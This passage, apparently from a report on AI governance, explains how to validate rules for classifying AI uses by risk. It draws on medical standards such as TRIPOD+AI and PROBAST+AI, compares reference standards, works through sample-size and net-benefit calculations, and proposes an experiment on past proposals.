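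Validation is easier, as long as nobody tunes the rule on the test cases, a mistake statisticians call data leakage. The appliedAI Institute for Europe came close to this when it rewrote its prompt partway through. The Ottawa researchers also changed their rules, but they then tested the revised rules on 453 more patients.

Checking a formula's logic doesn't show whether its results are right. Huang and colleagues used software to confirm that their security rubric never contradicts itself, and they also tried it on five open-source projects. When they raised the scores for a set of defences in one project, its overall index fell from 198 to 184, as the formula was designed to ensure. They state that the rubric doesn't predict how many attacks will happen. The foundation could likewise prove that its questionnaire always gives a verdict, and that adding a human reader never raises the score,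 without learning whether the verdicts are good.

Medicine now has written standards for reporting and assessing prediction models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 16 questions for judging how well researchers developed a model and 18 for judging how they tested it. The questions cover the people and data, the inputs, the outcome, and the analysis. An auditor could ask similar questions about a rule for AI use, such as whether the test cases resemble the proposals the organisation really gets, whether the people who answered the rule's questions already knew what had happened, whether the testers defined harm the same way for every case, and whether they had enough cases.

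Both standards are for health care, and medicine often falls short of them. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues used the original version of PROBAST and found a high risk of bias in nearly all the studies they reviewed. Collins and colleagues argue that testing is never finished, writing that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." The heart surgery score, for example, kept predicting 1995's death rates in later years. A sensible label for an AI rule would therefore state where, when and on what kind of case the rule was tested.

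No regulator or company appears to have taken a rule for AI uses through all four stages, though several have done parts of the process. The researchers who watched employees of a large company use a classification tool didn't score the resulting verdicts. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's reviewers had already seen the answers they were checking. New York's Comptroller repeated the city's checks on employers, but that tested the enforcement rather than the rule.

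### What counts as the right answer

An X-ray shows whether an ankle is broken, but no comparable test shows whether an AI use is acceptable. Aviation has a numerical target, under which a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. Levy and Perl point out that none of the main AI frameworks sets a figure for acceptable risk. Anyone testing a rule therefore has to choose a reference standard, and every candidate is incomplete.

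| Reference standard | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Informed opinion on the full facts | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Court or regulator rulings | The correct legal class | Undisputed cases, and harm that the law allows |
| Later incidents | Harm that happened | Harm that nobody noticed, and everything about refused uses |
| Views of affected people | Whether those who bear the consequences accept them | Harm that they can't see |

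The four standards can conflict. A panel might want a full review of the essay scorer and most applicants might object to it, while a court holds that private scholarships fall outside the law and no incident ever comes to light. A questionnaire that sends the tool to full review would be right by some standards and wrong by another. Testers should report the comparison with each standard separately, because people who disagree about values will also disagree about how to combine the results.

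Panels are the quickest to set up. If five experts judge independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. Even a perfect rule would then score only 94 per cent, because it would be marked wrong whenever the panel was wrong. Independence is also hard to get. Most of the biology specialists who forecast when AI would match virologists were wrong in the same direction, so a majority vote would not have corrected the error. Testers should keep the cases on which the panel splits and report them separately, because dropping them would make a rule look far better.

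Rulings have more authority, but they come slowly and cover only contested cases. The EU's duties for high-risk AI haven't taken effect yet, so it will be years before there are enough rulings to test a flowchart on.

The number of recorded incidents depends on how closely people look, even though incidents seem the most objective standard. American agencies have to monitor their high-impact uses but may leave the others unmonitored. If both groups did equal harm, the agencies would still find more of it among the high-impact uses, and the label would look accurate. The Ottawa researchers avoided this problem by telephoning the patients who were sent home under the rules. The equivalent for AI is to examine a random sample of lightly reviewed uses as carefully as those that got a closer review.

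A good review can also make a rule look bad. Suppose the foundation sends a tool to full review, finds that it marks down second-language writers, and has the vendor fix the problem. The tool then does no harm, so the referral looks like a false alarm in the incident record. The tester should count the problems reviewers found as well as those that appeared later.

Refused uses leave the worst gap in the evidence because they have no outcomes to record. A rule that refused everything would have no recorded failures. One partial remedy is to find an organisation that allowed a similar tool and see what happened. Another is to approve a few borderline proposals, chosen at random, as small trials that the organisation can undo. Such trials might be tolerable for a newsletter tool, but they would be unacceptable for software that ranks reports of child abuse.

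### How many cases a test needs

The flowchart experiment in Delft found 65.6 per cent correct answers without the flowchart and 71.9 per cent with it, from 32 answers each. A common rule of thumb gives the number of cases needed in each group to detect a difference of that size:

*n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²*

Here *p* is the average of the two proportions and *d* is the difference between them. The 16 comes from the conventional choices of a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that exists. Stiell and colleagues used the same conventions to plan their hospital trial. They calculated that they needed 293 patients per hospital in each period to detect a fall in X-rays from 80 to 70 per cent, and the rule of thumb gives 300.

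For the flowchart, *p* is 0.6875 and *d* is 0.0625, so each group needs about 880 classifications, more than 27 times as many as the experiment had. That figure assumes that every classification comes from a different person. Some people are better at the task than others, so 20 answers from one person provide less information than 20 answers from 20 people. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of answers per person and *r* is how strongly one person's answers resemble each other. With 20 answers per person and *r* at 0.05, each group needs about 1,720 classifications, or 86 people. The study also needs many cases, because a thousand people classifying four AI systems would show precisely how well the flowchart works on those four but little about how well it works on others.

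Testing a rule against real harm is much harder. If one approved use in 200 causes serious harm, an organisation that approves 400 uses will see about two such events, and there is a 13 per cent chance that it will see none. That is too few to tell a good rule from a poor one. To show that a new rule halves the harm, from one approval in 200 to one in 400, researchers would need about 9,600 approvals under each rule. Only a group of governments that pooled their records could hope to reach that number, and they would all have to record harm in the same way.

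### Weighing false alarms against missed harm

Accuracy would flatter a rule that flags nothing, just as it flattered the essay tool that recommended nobody. Medical researchers use net benefit instead, which gives credit for each true case and takes some of it back for each false alarm. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* states it as

*net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)*

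where *n* is the number of cases, TP the number of harmful uses that the procedure flags, and FP the number of harmless ones that it flags. The threshold *t* is the probability of harm above which a review is worth its cost. At 10 per cent, each false alarm costs a ninth of a catch.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 proposals are harmful. A rule flags 200 proposals and catches 40 of the harmful ones, with 160 false alarms. If nine false alarms cancel out one catch, the rule's net benefit is 0.040 − 0.160 ÷ 9, or 0.022. A committee flags 120 and catches 30, with 90 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.030 − 0.090 ÷ 9, or 0.020. Reviewing everything catches all 50 but wastes 950 reviews and scores −0.056, while reviewing nothing scores zero. The rule's score is equivalent to catching 22 harmful uses per 1,000 proposals with no false alarms.

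The rule's narrow win depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Needless reviews accepted per catch | Review everything | Rule | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.056 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.188 | 0.000 | 0.008 |

The rule catches ten more harmful uses than the committee but also raises 70 more false alarms, so it is better for anyone who would accept more than seven needless reviews per catch, which means a threshold below 12.5 per cent. Above that, the committee is better. If reviews take so little effort, or the harm is so grave, that the threshold is around 1 per cent, reviewing every use is better than relying on either. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests plotting such figures as a curve, with "preference"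 along the bottom and "benefit" up the side. A procedure can be recommended if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. In this example, neither the rule nor the committee has the highest benefit across the whole table.

Earlier examples used the same nine-to-one ratio for refusals. A needless review is usually much less serious than a needless refusal, so an organisation should normally set a lower threshold for review than for refusal. These 1,000 proposals include only 50 harmful uses, which is too few to compare procedures reliably. To be reasonably sure of telling a procedure that catches 80 per cent of harmful uses from one that catches 60 per cent, testers would need about 84 harmful uses for each procedure.

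### An experiment that an organisation could run now

A small experiment on past proposals could compare the three ways of deciding without waiting for years of incidents. The foundation or a government department could start with its own files. American agencies could draw on the 110 uses that they presumed high-impact and then decided were not, mixed with uses that kept the label.

The organisers would choose 56 past proposals and restore each file to what the decision-makers had at the time, without names or later news. If only 5 per cent of proposals are harmful, a random 56 would contain about three, so the organisers should include around 20 that later caused trouble or that a careful review found flawed. They can correct for this oversampling afterwards, because the net benefit formula requires only the share of harmful cases that a procedure flags (say, 80 per cent), the share of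 harmless cases it flags (say, 17 per cent) and the true share of harmful proposals.

Five experts with no other role in the study would judge every case independently, with as much time and information as they want. Their majority verdict would be the main reference standard. Where a case has a later record, that record would be a second standard.

Next, the organisers would assign 42 staff at random to three groups of 14. One group would apply the rule, another would use structured judgment, and the third would decide unaided. Each person would judge 20 of the 56 proposals, so every proposal would get five independent verdicts from each group. No one would judge the same proposal under two methods, which would remove the practice effect that made the flowchart experiment hard to interpret.

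With 280 verdicts per group, the experiment could detect a rise from 65 to 80 per cent correct, allowing for repeated answers from the same people. It would miss a gain as small as the flowchart's six points. That seems acceptable, because a rule that improves accuracy so little may not be worth writing. The organisers should name their main comparison before they start, because making three comparisons raises the odds of finding a difference by chance.

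The organisers can also use the data from the group that rates factors to test whether the sum of each person's ratings does better than that person's own verdict, as it did for the doctors who rated Hodgkin's biopsies. They should also calculate alpha for each group, record how long people take, and give everyone a few disguised repeats some weeks later to measure noise.

The staff would need about 280 hours at 20 minutes a case, and the experts would need another 140 at half an hour a file. The total of about 420 hours is equivalent to 28 full reviews at 15 hours each. A large department could spare that time once for a rule it will apply to hundreds of proposals.

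Participants in such an experiment gain nothing from a lighter verdict, so it can't show how people answer when they want the tool. To test that, a government would have to do what the Paris researchers did. It could randomly choose half its departments to adopt the rule, leave the rest unchanged for a year, and have outsiders re-score a sample of proposals from both groups.
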